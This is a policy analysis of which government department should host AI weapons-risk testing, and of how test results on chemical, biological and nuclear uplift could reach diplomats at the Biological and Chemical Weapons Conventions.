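The most awkward objection is that a commerce ministry also promotes its country's industry. The US Commerce Department is setting up a center to be the "primary national gateway" for exporting American AI, according to the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026). The department's AI testers have commercial duties too. NIST lists among their tasks guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards.

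If the center found that an American model gave a novice substantial help with nerve agents, foreign governments could use the finding to justify the kind of regulation the center is supposed to resist. The center's leaders would therefore have a reason to delay the report or soften its summary, even if the scientists did their work honestly.

*Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) reports that when Britain's taskforce became the institute, the work of finding new uses for AI in public services and strengthening the country's AI capabilities stayed elsewhere in the science department. This reduced the conflict between promoting AI and testing it, but the testers still answer to the same minister as the people who promote it. *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024) describes a further worry that institutes will lose their independence because they need good relations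 with the companies they test. Civilian testers rely on those companies' trust for access, which can make them reluctant to offend.

Kelly saw no conflict between promoting AI and testing it. She argued that safety creates trust, trust leads people to adopt AI, and adoption drives innovation. This reasoning works well for faults that customers notice, but much less well for weapons risks, because most of the people harmed would not be customers. A bank choosing a chatbot, for example, has little commercial reason to care whether the same model would help a stranger make sarin.

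Defence ministries and intelligence agencies have conflicts of interest too. They buy and use AI, so they may not welcome a finding that would restrict a useful model. The institute also published its 2024 finding about Claude's weak safeguards while it was part of the Commerce Department. Its published evaluations of two Chinese developers' models, DeepSeek's and GLM-5.2, came later, under an administration keen to promote American AI. The focus on Chinese models could reflect favouritism, or just that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were easy to obtain. None of this shows that officials have altered a result, but the conflict is real enough that a foreign diplomat could reasonably ask who approved a report before it came out.

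### What the founders had in mind for diplomacy

Both governments thought about foreign cooperation from the start. Britain promised to share test results, when it could do so safely, with other countries where the models would be used. It also had the institute support Yoshua Bengio, the researcher chairing an international scientific report on AI. Kelly wanted the network of institutes to "bring the nerds together" to agree on methods and perhaps test some models jointly. Intelligence agencies share secrets with close allies, but would find it harder to discuss their methods with so many countries.

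The center's duty to protect American commercial interests may make some foreign partners wary. They can at least rerun a shared test themselves, which they couldn't do with a classified one. But Kelly was talking about "trusted allies and partners", and a BWC meeting also includes Russia, China and Iran. An agreement between scientists from allied countries on how to test a model doesn't give a negotiator a position to take at that meeting.

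The civilian institutes' biggest advantage for diplomacy is probably that they publish reports, which other delegations can check for themselves. Access to models, skill in measurement and easier hiring should improve the findings, but they don't help the findings reach diplomats.

Neither government's founding document mentions treaty delegations. The British paper includes biology, chemistry and weapons acquisition among the subjects for testing and refers to future "technically grounded international governance", but it doesn't name the BWC, the CWC or the Foreign Office. The American announcement names Britain's institute as a partner and mentions the Secretary of State as Raimondo's co-author on a newspaper article. Kelly told CSIS that the institute worked closely with the State Department, but she was talking about American leadership on AI safety and the network of institutes. Her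 interviewer raised the International Atomic Energy Agency as a possible model for that network, but doubted that it fitted. Kelly replied that her team had learned from people who run such organisations and wanted something decentralised and nimble. The founders were planning cooperation on AI itself, and there is no sign that they considered what arms-control diplomats would need and decided against providing it.

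## The case for a security, defence or energy department

Civilian institutes lack weapons knowledge and plan to borrow it. Advocates of giving the work to a defence, energy or intelligence department doubt that borrowing is enough, because a tester who doesn't know the right answer can't tell whether a model has given it. They also point out that these departments have intelligence reports and secure buildings, and usually more influence over government policy.

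### Judging an answer

A model's advice about weapons can be fluent, detailed and wrong. Anthropic had specialists in chemical and biological defence try to develop catastrophic plans with Claude Mythos 5.1, one of its 2026 models. They found calculations that were off by a factor of ten or more, and yield and dose figures that were guesses. People who knew how to challenge the model caught more of these errors, while others carried them into their plans. A tester without that knowledge could easily rate a useless plan as dangerous, or overlook a short remark that a weapons chemist would recognise as valuable.

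The specialists also disagreed at times. Two chemistry experts thought the model was about as helpful as a knowledgeable colleague, while a third gave it zero out of four, meaning it offered nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search. With so few raters, it's hard to know who is right. A defence laboratory has a better chance of finding out, since the CWC lets states keep small amounts of nerve agents for research on protection. Its chemists can check a doubtful step against old records or by experiment.

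### Nuclear secrets and published biology

The argument is strongest for nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Security* explains that, under the Atomic Energy Act, information that would help somebody design, make or use a nuclear weapon is Restricted Data. *Getting Started With Classified*, a staff guide from Sandia National Laboratories, one of the weapons laboratories, also counts information about producing nuclear material for bombs as Restricted Data. The people cleared to see the most sensitive of this information work mostly for the Energy Department and its laboratories.

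Suppose a NIST scientist without clearance for nuclear weapons information asks a model about a problem in warhead design and gets a confident reply. The scientist can't look up the correct answer because it is classified, and a weapons designer who confirmed that the model was right would be giving away the secret.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after nuclear warheads, tests AI models itself. A 2024 presidential memorandum gave the department this job. In April 2024, the NNSA began trying to draw dangerous nuclear information out of Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic runs no nuclear tests of its own. The NNSA gives the company only broad scores and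 guidance, and Anthropic doesn't publish the results.

Testing for biological weapons is much more open, because most of the knowledge is in scientific journals and a civilian virologist can grade the answers. Anthropic published its biology tests of Claude Opus 4.5 in some detail. In one, experts with doctorates wrote plans for reconstructing a difficult virus, and those who had the model scored 1.97 times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic had decided beforehand to treat anything above 2 as an important warning. It admitted that a good written plan may be weak evidence of success in a laboratory. The US center's staff spent a week probing the same model for dangerous biological ideas and did not need Restricted Data.

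Some biological knowledge is secret too, especially what past state programmes learned about turning a pathogen into a weapon. A defence laboratory would therefore be better at judging the later stages of a plan. The earlier stages, which a novice has to get through first, rely mostly on published science.

This limits how useful the nuclear example is for treaty diplomacy. The main obstacle to a first nuclear bomb is probably getting the fissile material, which international inspectors already monitor and AI can't supply. BWC delegations need evidence about AI more than nuclear delegations do, and the argument from secrecy is weaker for biological weapons.

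### Intelligence, buildings and rank

Intelligence agencies may know which steps in making a weapon real groups are failing at. If a terrorist group can grow a pathogen but can't store it, a model that explains how to grow it adds little danger, while one that solves the storage problem could add a great deal, even if it scores lower on a biology exam. Anthropic concedes that it isn't sure how the uplift it measures translates into real-world risk, and good intelligence would presumably reduce that uncertainty.

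Testers don't have to join an intelligence agency to benefit from this. An agency can ask them to concentrate on storage without telling them why. The NNSA has done something similar with nuclear secrets. After a year of testing Claude, it gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might be about building a weapon, written so that people without clearances could read it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations from harmless ones. On several hundred artificial examples, whose labels the NNSA checked, the classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying conversations and raised no false alarms. In real use, it sometimes flagged people discussing news from the Middle East. An agency can evidently turn some secret knowledge into a form that outsiders can use, though preparing this list took a willing agency and a lot of time.

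Secure facilities are harder to lend. A classified test of a large model needs powerful computers on which both the secrets and the company's model are safe. According to a bill the US Congress considered in 2024, the 17 national laboratories have more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, and the NNSA already runs classified computers to maintain the nuclear stockpile. In June 2026 the agency opened a cloud computing system authorised for secret Restricted Data, built with Amazon Web Services (NNSA, 2026). The US center would have to build a comparable system or ask to use this one.

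Rank also matters, because the Secretaries of Defense and Energy are members of the National Security Council by law and the Secretary of Commerce is not. A president can invite the Commerce Secretary, but someone has to think of doing so. If departments disagree about a sentence on AI in a treaty brief, a Pentagon official is therefore more likely to be at the meeting than someone from NIST.

### Bills to use the Energy Department

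A 2024 bill would have given the Department of Energy $2.4 billion a year for five years to develop AI and evaluate its risks, according to AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act*. The bill did not become law.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed much stronger powers in September 2025. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would require the Energy Department to set up a testing programme within 90 days. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that only very large models reach, would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data and the models themselves. A developer that released a model without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

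The department would offer classified tests, including attempts by expert teams to get past a model's safeguards. It would arrange classified independent reviews where feasible. Each company would get a report on its own model, and Congress would get a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The Senate bill covered in Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) requires companies to participate and provide information, but sets no score that a model has to reach. This is milder than the article's description of a ban on releasing a model until it meets the bill's safety criteria.

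The risk that terrorists or hostile states will weaponise a model is only one of the bill's concerns. It also covers loss of control over AI, threats to infrastructure, and damage to civil liberties and labour markets, and the word "nuclear" doesn't appear in it. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025) likewise presents the programme as protection for national security, civil liberties and workers. The Energy Department knows a lot about warheads but has no special expertise in unemployment. The sponsors may have chosen it for its computers and its experience with handling secrets, or because they wanted a tougher host than the Commerce Department.

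A House bill from July 2026 follows the argument from secret knowledge more closely. The *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), or ATOMIC Act, would direct the NNSA to test the largest developers' models for nuclear risks only. Its sponsors are Celeste Maloy, a Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a Democrat. Maloy argued that the national laboratories already have the world's leading nuclear security experts (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act*, 2026). Testers would already have to know the secret to recognise one of the incidents the programme would look for, a model generating Restricted Data (KSL, *Can we keep AI from risking national security?*, 2026).

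The ATOMIC Act would leave biology and chemistry where they are. That division of labour seems sensible, and it would allow the main institute to stay in a civilian department.

Intelligence agencies can do more than test AI models for weapons capabilities. A bill described on Congress.wiki (2025) would have the NSA write guidance on protecting advanced models from theft. The agency is well suited to that job, which doesn't require expertise in virology.

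### Secrecy, companies and allies

Classified testing is hard for outsiders to check. The White House finished a framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but planned to show it only to participating companies, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Semafor objected that nobody approves medicines or checks car safety by secret methods. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly warns against accepting AI's high-stakes outputs solely out of trust in institutions.

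Supporters of security placement can reply that secret work still gets reviewed. America's weapons laboratories have long criticised one another's designs, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill provides for reviewers from outside the programme. This is a good answer to the worry that testers will make mistakes, but it won't persuade a foreign delegation, which has no way of knowing what the reviewers saw. A classified result can still help the American delegation decide which proposals to resist.

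Companies might also share less with a department that buys their products or has quarrelled with them. In February 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over safeguards, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply chain risk, as PBS NewsHour's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026) reported. Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* reported that the Energy Department then began reviewing all its contracts with the company. The review presumably included the nuclear work, but it doesn't show that the testing stopped.

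The episode is awkward for both sides. A dispute about how the armed forces use a model put safety work in another department at risk, which is what defenders of civilian placement fear. But the president's order covered every agency, so working for the Commerce Department would not have exempted testers. Hawley and Blumenthal would make cooperation compulsory, which would secure access to the models but probably make developers less candid.

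Closer ties create security problems for the government, too. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* warns that sensitive data moves among more organisations, some with weaker protection, which gives hackers more places to attack. Although the most secret weapons systems stay on separate networks, much of the related research doesn't.

Sharing classified tests with allies is a harder problem. Axios reported in August 2026 that it was unclear whether any foreign government would get early access to models under the White House framework. Britain would probably fare best, because it has shared nuclear weapons information with the United States under a treaty since 1958. Japan's AI institute has no such arrangement. Most other members of the Biological Weapons Convention would never see a classified American test.

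Intelligence agencies may work no more closely with treaty diplomats than NIST does. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director decides when to share classified assessments of models' hacking abilities with developers and researchers, according to the letter from Senator Ted Budd's office. An agency used to controlling information that tightly isn't an obvious source of background papers for arms-control delegations in Geneva.

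The Energy Department and the Pentagon have a better claim, since both comment on treaty briefs and their laboratories advise negotiators. An AI tester at a weapons laboratory might talk to a colleague who is about to leave for a treaty meeting. But these organisations are very large, and the two might equally work in different states. Neither the Hawley–Blumenthal bill nor the announcement of the ATOMIC Act mentions informing diplomats. The bill would send test results to companies and Congress, and the announcement promises reports to Congress.

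### The State Department's absence

None of these bills proposes the State Department as host, though it would be the obvious choice, perhaps through its arms-control bureau, if being close to diplomats is so valuable. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill mentions the Secretary of State once, in defining a foreign terrorist organisation. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes jobs that a presidential memorandum gives to the Pentagon, the NSA, the FBI and the Director of National Intelligence's office, but none for the State Department.

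The State Department may be missing from these bills partly because of how Congress assigns bills to committees. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill went to the Senate's commerce and science committee, and the ATOMIC Act went to the House Science Committee, as ExchangeMonitor's *Bill to direct NNSA to establish AI program reaches House committee* (2026) reported. The committees that oversee the State Department would have had little opportunity to add it.

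The department would also be a poor place to run tests. It has no weapons laboratories or large computers for AI, and many of its officers change jobs every few years. AI companies mostly deal with other parts of the government. Foreign governments might suspect that its negotiators had shaped a finding to suit their position, just as they might suspect the Commerce Department of protecting American companies.

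If the State Department employed its own testers, diplomats could choose questions that matter to a treaty, schedule tests so that results arrived before a meeting, and insist on a comparison that other delegations would accept. But the testers would need access to the same models and the same weapons knowledge as testers elsewhere, and on the most sensitive nuclear questions they would still have to ask the Energy Department whether an answer was right.

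## The case for a formal channel to diplomats instead of a move

People who favour a formal channel think an institute's host ministry matters less than how its results reach diplomats. If diplomats had a dependable way to tell the institute what they needed and by when, they could choose test questions and get results before a meeting without employing any testers. An institute that has never seen the treaty calendar will miss its deadlines whichever ministry it sits in. Leaving the institute where it is also keeps its agreements with companies in place, and the weapons laboratories can go on doing the classified tests.

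### Who has proposed what

Since 2024, many groups have called for better scientific advice to the Biological Weapons Convention. Few mention AI safety institutes, and no think tank, parliamentary committee or other body seems to have published a detailed plan for linking an institute to a treaty delegation.

The closest proposal comes from INHR, a Geneva group that co-hosts a dialogue on military AI among Chinese, American and other experts. Its *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) asks each government to name an "official technical point of contact" on AI and biology to connect its security agencies, disease-control agencies and AI institute. A separate recommendation proposes such a contact point for dealings with other governments. Organisations from China, Russia, India and the United States endorsed the recommendations. The recommendation on domestic contacts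 leaves out foreign ministries, but a delegation in Geneva could use the same contact point.

Mahmood wants Congress to require the US center to write a quarterly report, with a classified annex, for senior officials, including Cabinet secretaries. The Secretary of State would therefore get a copy, but the report would be about international competition in AI, and Mahmood doesn't suggest that the center work directly with the State Department's Bureau of Emerging Threats. Participants at a February 2025 workshop in Paris on AI safety institutes and biology called for AI and biosecurity specialists to share information, mainly for early warning, in ways that protect privacy (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025, *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures*).

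Other proposals concern science in general. The International Science Council (2025) has proposed a "dedicated advisory body" to follow research relevant to the BWC, and NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, called in September 2025 for a formal review mechanism. Either could cover AI, but the case for them doesn't depend on any government having an AI institute. Supporters of a channel from the institutes therefore have to base its details on the ways governments already share staff and papers.

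### Five routes and what they cost

A liaison officer would be an institute scientist whom diplomats can call, and who tells them about results they wouldn't know to ask for. CBW Events' *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026) explains why a conversation may work better than a written request. The wording of a question shapes the answer, and experts may know something relevant that officials don't. Officials often overlook this and imagine that they just pose a question and experts send back an answer. A diplomat who asks whether a model can make a biological weapon will probably get a vague reply. A liaison officer could suggest asking how much further novices get with the model than with a search engine.

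One full-time liaison officer would be 3 to 5% of the US center's staff, so a half-time post seems more realistic. The officer would also be dealing with a weak part of the State Department. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the department favours its regional and country offices and has consistently marginalised its arms-control side.

A scientist on loan to the arms-control bureau would sit with the people who write the briefs, and could suggest a paragraph on AI before anybody had drafted one. But the institute would lose that person for a year or two, long enough for their knowledge of AI models to go out of date. The State Department could instead borrow staff from universities, non-profits and federally funded research centres, under a law Mahmood describes that lets agencies share the cost with those institutions. It could also use the US Tech Force, a programme announced in December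 2025 that places technical fellows in agencies for one or two years. People from either source would understand AI, but wouldn't automatically see the center's unpublished results.

With a standing seat in clearance, the institute would receive every draft position mentioning AI before a delegation could use it. This would take little work, since it only requires adding an address to a distribution list. In the United States, it would also stop the Commerce Department from approving a paragraph on AI that its own testers hadn't read. But it would give one more office the power to delay a brief, and the US center's duty to protect American companies from foreign regulation might influence its objections. Clearance also comes late in drafting, when a reviewer can correct a sentence about AI but will find it harder to add a subject the drafter never thought of.

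An unclassified digest would be a few pages sent to the foreign ministry before each treaty meeting. It could cover what the newest models help people do, what the testers compared them with, what has changed since the last meeting, and how confident the testers are. Speakers at a UNIDIR event during the BWC's August session argued for this kind of document, drawing on the experience of the UN Secretary-General's science advisers (UNIDIR, 2026). They said scientific advice works "only once translated for a diplomatic audience", and recommended short briefs and informal briefings. One digest in early November could serve both the CWC conference later that month and the BWC meetings in December. Companies would have to agree to the use of any unpublished results, and diplomats might not read the digest.

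Putting an institute scientist on the delegation is the most visible route, but in an ordinary year it would probably achieve the least for the effort. It would take a week or more of the scientist's time and, in the United States, would go against the policy of keeping delegations small. An AI tester would have had little to add at the BWC working group's August 2026 session, where delegates discussed whether "biannual" meant twice a year or every two years, and whether a report on international cooperation "may", "should" or "will" appear.

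Still, a scientist can sometimes help in ways a paper can't. The United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group* records a long argument about whether experts advising the treaty should declare conflicts of interest. The chair kept asking who would be punished if an expert lied. Canada's delegate, who mentioned having a scientific background, explained that scientists make such declarations routinely and that they aren't meant to punish anyone. Delegates didn't settle the question that day, but the discussion improved. However, any scientist could have explained this.

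Diplomats also have other sources of information. The U.S. Department of State has invited outside groups to propose ways to identify and counter the proliferation risks of AI models that design chemicals. More than 100 experts met in California in April 2026 to discuss AI and nuclear and biological weapons (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026, *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*). Such meetings are useful for finding out whom to contact, but they don't oblige anyone to send information to a delegation.

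### An advisory body for all BWC members

Most BWC members have no AI institute, so a national channel would do nothing for them directly. The treaty's working group has been negotiating a scientific advisory mechanism that would inform all of them together. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) sets out the design:

- Each member could nominate one expert to a Review Group, which would meet for four days a year and make a broad assessment of the chosen topics.
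- A Reporting Committee of up to 25 experts, serving as individuals, would hold two three-day meetings a year and write a report with findings and recommendations.
- Temporary working groups of up to 15 people, including outside specialists, could study narrow technical questions.

The mechanism would only advise. Its reports would need consensus among the experts but would include minority views. The BWC's support unit, which has four staff, would gain three more. A tester from an AI institute could join as a national nominee or as a specialist in a temporary group.

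Scientists have already tried something similar on AI. The InterAcademy Partnership's *Exploring possible impact of AI on Biosecurity and International Cooperation* (2024) describes a two-day simulation in Trieste with 38 participants from 32 countries. A scientist from the Pasteur Institute of Iran and one from an American national laboratory helped run it. Participants suggested a primer on AI for BWC members and a continuous review of new developments, possibly as a standing agenda item for the advisory body. The exercise is encouraging evidence that experts from rival states can agree on a text about AI. But the organisers chose the participants, nobody could quote them by name, and the group didn't try to write recommendations.

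The Trieste report also shows how quickly such advice goes out of date. In February 2024 the participants noted that AI tools for designing proteins didn't scale up to more complex systems such as viruses. By August 2026 the working group's chair was citing reports that AI had designed viruses never seen in nature.

One of the main disputes at the August session was over when reports should be delivered. Russia wanted them to go to the review conferences held every five years, arguing that the treaty assigns scientific review to those meetings. Britain replied that saving up five annual reports "seriously undermines the value" of the advice. CBW Events describes a compromise under which the Review Group would report to members every year and the review conference would receive a five-year compilation.

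Several other points were still open when the session ended. The chair had set aside the questions of which decisions need consensus and what powers the annual meeting should have. Many delegations insisted on wording about geographical and gender balance among the experts, but the United States rejected it. By 21 August, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the text of the working group's full report, compared with formal agreement on about half in December 2025. All of this is provisional until they adopt the report, and the final session opens on 7 December 2026.

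If they succeed, the 2027 review conference could create the mechanism, though its first report would probably not arrive before 2028. The chair has warned that decisions the conference can't put into effect immediately might have to wait until 2032.

The dispute over consensus matters for AI because a consensus rule could let a single state keep AI off the mechanism's list of broad themes for five years. CBW Events reported that, under draft wording delegates discussed in February 2026, the review conference would choose those themes by consensus. Some delegations wanted to delete the words "by consensus", though their objection was that the working group shouldn't dictate how the conference makes decisions.

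### Would better advice change anything?

A sceptic can accept that all these routes would work and still doubt that they are worth the trouble, because delegations may have no agenda item on which to use the findings. Early sessions of the BWC working group included broad discussions of scientific advice, but by August 2026 delegates were mostly arguing over legal wording and would not have used even an excellent digest on AI.

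This is a fair description of one negotiation in its last year, but delegates have other chances to talk about AI. The annual meeting includes a general debate. UNIDIR and the treaty's support unit run online briefings, such as UNIDIR's *Navigating frontier artificial intelligence*, held on 5 February 2026. An institute's scientists could offer to speak at a briefing without waiting for members to agree. The 2027 review conference is expected to set up a group on compliance and verification, where delegates may need to judge President Trump's proposed AI verification system. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that such a system could help members collect and interpret information, but couldn't create a verification regime that they haven't agreed to.

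A harder objection is that better advice changes nothing in a deadlocked treaty. Delegations understood the science in August, but Russia held back agreement on uncontroversial paragraphs about the advisory mechanism until others accepted a disputed paragraph elsewhere in the report. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 review conference, warned at the closing meeting that without agreement in December "the whole process risks imploding", according to the United Nations transcript. Some delegates have privately wondered whether a different forum might do more to control biological weapons. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, thinks the 1925 Geneva Protocol would be an obvious choice. The protocol bans the use of such weapons, and he thinks it could cover scientific advice on investigating alleged attacks.

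Supporters of a channel can answer that much of the BWC is for governments to carry out at home. An official who learns that AI models often fail to refuse dangerous requests can tighten national rules without Russia's or Iran's consent. But the official could get the same finding directly from the institute, without a diplomat. The deadlock objection therefore refutes the claim that a channel would soon strengthen the treaty, but not the more modest claim that a well-informed delegation would make fewer mistakes about AI and be ready if serious negotiations began.

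The remaining worry is that detailed results could help somebody build a weapon. If testers report exactly which step a model helps with, they also tell a weapons programme where to use it. NTI and Concordia AI have set up a working group for organisations in China, the EU, Britain and the United States that test AI models' biological abilities. The group limits members to "high-level, non-operational discussion" of published methods and won't evaluate individual models (NTI, 2026). A digest for diplomats could follow similar rules on detail. For most statements, a delegation needs the size of the uplift, the comparison group and the testers' confidence, none of which explains how to build a weapon. The digest would be somewhat less persuasive, because a sceptical delegate could ask for details that the testers had good reason to withhold.

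The routes hold up differently against these objections:

| Route | No agenda item | Deadlock | Dangerous information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liaison officer | Holds up, since the officer can advise between meetings | Helps a delegation judge other states' proposals | Holds up if both sides have clearances |
| Scientist on loan | Holds up, and can suggest where to raise AI | Same as for a liaison officer | Holds up, since the work stays in government offices |
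| Seat in clearance | Fails, because there may be no draft on AI to clear | Keeps errors out of statements | Holds up |
| Unclassified digest | Holds up if delegates use it in general debate or private talks | Other governments can act on it at home | Weaker, because it must omit details |
| Scientist on the delegation | Mostly fails | Mostly fails, since the disputes are political | Weaker, because other delegates may press for details |
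| BWC advisory mechanism | Holds up, since it would produce a yearly report | Fails if members block its creation or keep AI off its list | Most exposed, since every member can nominate an expert |

For a government that already has an institute, the digest and a part-time liaison officer look like the best value. Both depend on institute staff having time, and a paper nobody has commissioned is the easiest to drop. A formal instruction naming the recipient and due date would make the digest harder to skip and give diplomats grounds to complain if it didn't arrive.

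## Do taskings and joint bodies make up for distance? The United States to May 2026

The United States has already tried giving its AI testers formal instructions, with due dates and recipients for the results. In October 2024 President Biden told the AI Safety Institute what to test and by when. A month later the institute set up a task force with the Pentagon, the Energy Department and other agencies. The Trump administration kept the task force and gave the testers more instructions. Neither president moved the testers out of the Commerce Department, so the period up to May 2026 is a fair test of whether a civilian institute can serve national security from there, and whether any of its results reach diplomats.

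### The memorandum of October 2024

Biden signed the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) on 24 October. It made the institute the government's main point of contact with AI companies for voluntary testing. The institute was to lead unclassified tests of new models before release, covering hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and models' ability to act on their own. The memorandum assigned nuclear risks to the Energy Department.

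Other agencies were to build classified tests in the subjects they knew best. Any agency that tested a model had to send the institute its results within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information. On paper, this made a civilian body the one place that received all the government's safety results.

The memorandum counted its deadlines in days from signature, which gives these dates for the main tasks:

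| Task | Who had to do it | Due | Who was to get the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build classified tests of hacking ability | National Security Agency (NSA) | 21 February 2025 | The institute |
| Build tests for nuclear and radiological risks | Energy Department, mainly its nuclear security agency (NNSA) | 21 February 2025 | The institute, and the president in a yearly assessment |
| Write a strategy on international AI norms | State Department | 21 February 2025 | Not specified |
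| Test at least two advanced models before release | The institute | 22 April 2025 | The national security adviser, the developers, and other agencies "as appropriate" |
| Issue guidance on measuring weapons-related abilities | The institute | 22 April 2025 | AI developers |
| Plan classified chemical and biological tests | Energy, Homeland Security and the institute | 22 May 2025 | The national security adviser |
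| Report on all safety tests, then repeat yearly | The institute | 21 July 2025 | The president, and other agencies "as appropriate" |

Classified testing for chemical and biological weapons was the part of the programme that delegations to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) most needed, and it was the least advanced. The Energy Department had 180 days to finish its first nuclear evaluation of a leading model, but for chemistry and biology the three agencies only had to produce a plan within 210 days. Homeland Security was to supply information about real threats and help interpret results, and the Energy Department was to start a pilot project with suitable facilities by July 2025.

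The plan also had to include safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for work on offensive weapons, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) noted in its summary. This is partly a treaty problem because, although the BWC allows defensive research, a hostile government could portray secret American experiments with AI and pathogens as a breach, and the American delegation in Geneva would have to answer. Even so, the memorandum didn't name the State Department among the agencies writing or advising on the plan, so the department could take part only as one of the "other relevant agencies".

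The State Department was to write a strategy for promoting international norms on AI, with the Pentagon, Commerce, Homeland Security, the US mission to the UN and the foreign aid agency. The strategy was to cover allies, competitors, the UN and the G7. This part of the memorandum mentions the regimes against biological, chemical and nuclear weapons only as examples of how the United States had shaped rules for earlier technologies. Nobody was assigned to tell the delegations to those regimes what the AI tests had found.

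State also sat on a coordination group of agencies' chief AI officers, led by the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence's office. But that group dealt with the government's own use of AI in national security systems. Commerce wasn't a named member, though other agencies could join.

### What survived January 2025

All the dates in the table fell after President Trump took office on 20 January 2025. Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI that month. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) recounts that he also signed an order telling senior officials to end Biden's measures to regulate advanced models. The institute survived, perhaps because the 2023 order hadn't directly created it, as Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, pointed out at the time.

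The memorandum also stayed in place, at least formally, for more than 16 months under Trump. In January 2025 the Institute for Law & AI noted that he could rescind it on his first day, but thought that some of it fitted his first administration's approach and that national security policy tends to change less between presidents. Trump replaced it in June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The new memorandum isn't addressed to the Commerce Department, and its one specific task for the State Department is to develop a strategy for engaging allies and sharing intelligence findings about threats from foreign AI.

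It is unclear how far agencies followed the old instructions in the meantime. The institute probably met its target of testing two models, since NIST's news list includes two joint tests with Britain's institute from around the end of 2024. Neither the plan for classified chemical and biological tests nor the institute's annual report seems to be public, but the institute may have written them, since both were meant for the White House. However, its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, stepped down shortly after the inauguration, according to Fortune (2026). Officials also had orders to find and remove Biden's AI policies, so a cautious manager might well have let a deadline pass.

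The NNSA's tests of AI models for nuclear risks were probably less exposed to the change of president. The agency had been testing Claude for six months before the memorandum, with its own staff and a willing company. An instruction to continue funded work is much easier to sustain than an instruction to start something new.

When the institute's first annual report fell due, Marco Rubio happened to be both Secretary of State and acting national security adviser, according to a White House statement reproduced by the law firm Katten. He signed the introduction to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) that same month as national security adviser. So if the institute submitted its report, it went to the man who also ran the department in charge of treaty delegations. But a report to the national security adviser would normally go to White House staff, and no rule required Rubio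 to pass it to his arms-control bureau, so it might still not have reached the officer drafting a paper for Geneva.

### The TRAINS task force

The institute announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security task force, or TRAINS, on 20 November 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, it was meant to put the October memorandum's approach into practice. The institute chairs it. The other founding members were:

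- the Pentagon, including its Chief Digital and AI Office and the NSA
- ten national laboratories, together with the Energy Department, which owns them
- Homeland Security and its cyber defence arm, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect power grids, hospitals and other essential services from hackers
- the National Institutes of Health, the medical research agency within the health department

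Each member lends experts, equipment and other resources. Together, the members design tests, assess risks and try to provoke models into dangerous behaviour (red-teaming). Their subjects include nuclear, chemical and biological security, hacking, infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

NIST doesn't explain who does what in a particular test. For a chemistry test, the institute would presumably get the model from the developer and design the experiment, and a national laboratory would supply chemists to grade the answers. Homeland Security could identify the steps that real groups struggle with. Defenders of civilian institutes rely on this kind of borrowed weapons knowledge, and the weapons departments agreed to the arrangement within a month of the memorandum. One of the ten laboratories, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2024), announced its membership that December.

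The State Department was not a founding member, although it and the Commerce Department co-hosted the first meeting of the international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco that same week. Commerce officials evidently saw the diplomats as partners in international cooperation on AI, but either didn't consider them for weapons testing or didn't want them involved in it.

By May 2026, TRAINS had participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST's update of its original announcement. NIST's summary lists six founding agencies, which would mean at least five have joined since. Counting CISA and the Pentagon's AI office separately gives eight founders and perhaps only three newcomers. NIST does not name the newcomers. The State Department could be one, but no public announcement seems to show that it has joined. Even if it has, its representative might come from the Bureau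 of Emerging Threats, which follows AI, rather than from the bureau that writes treaty briefs.

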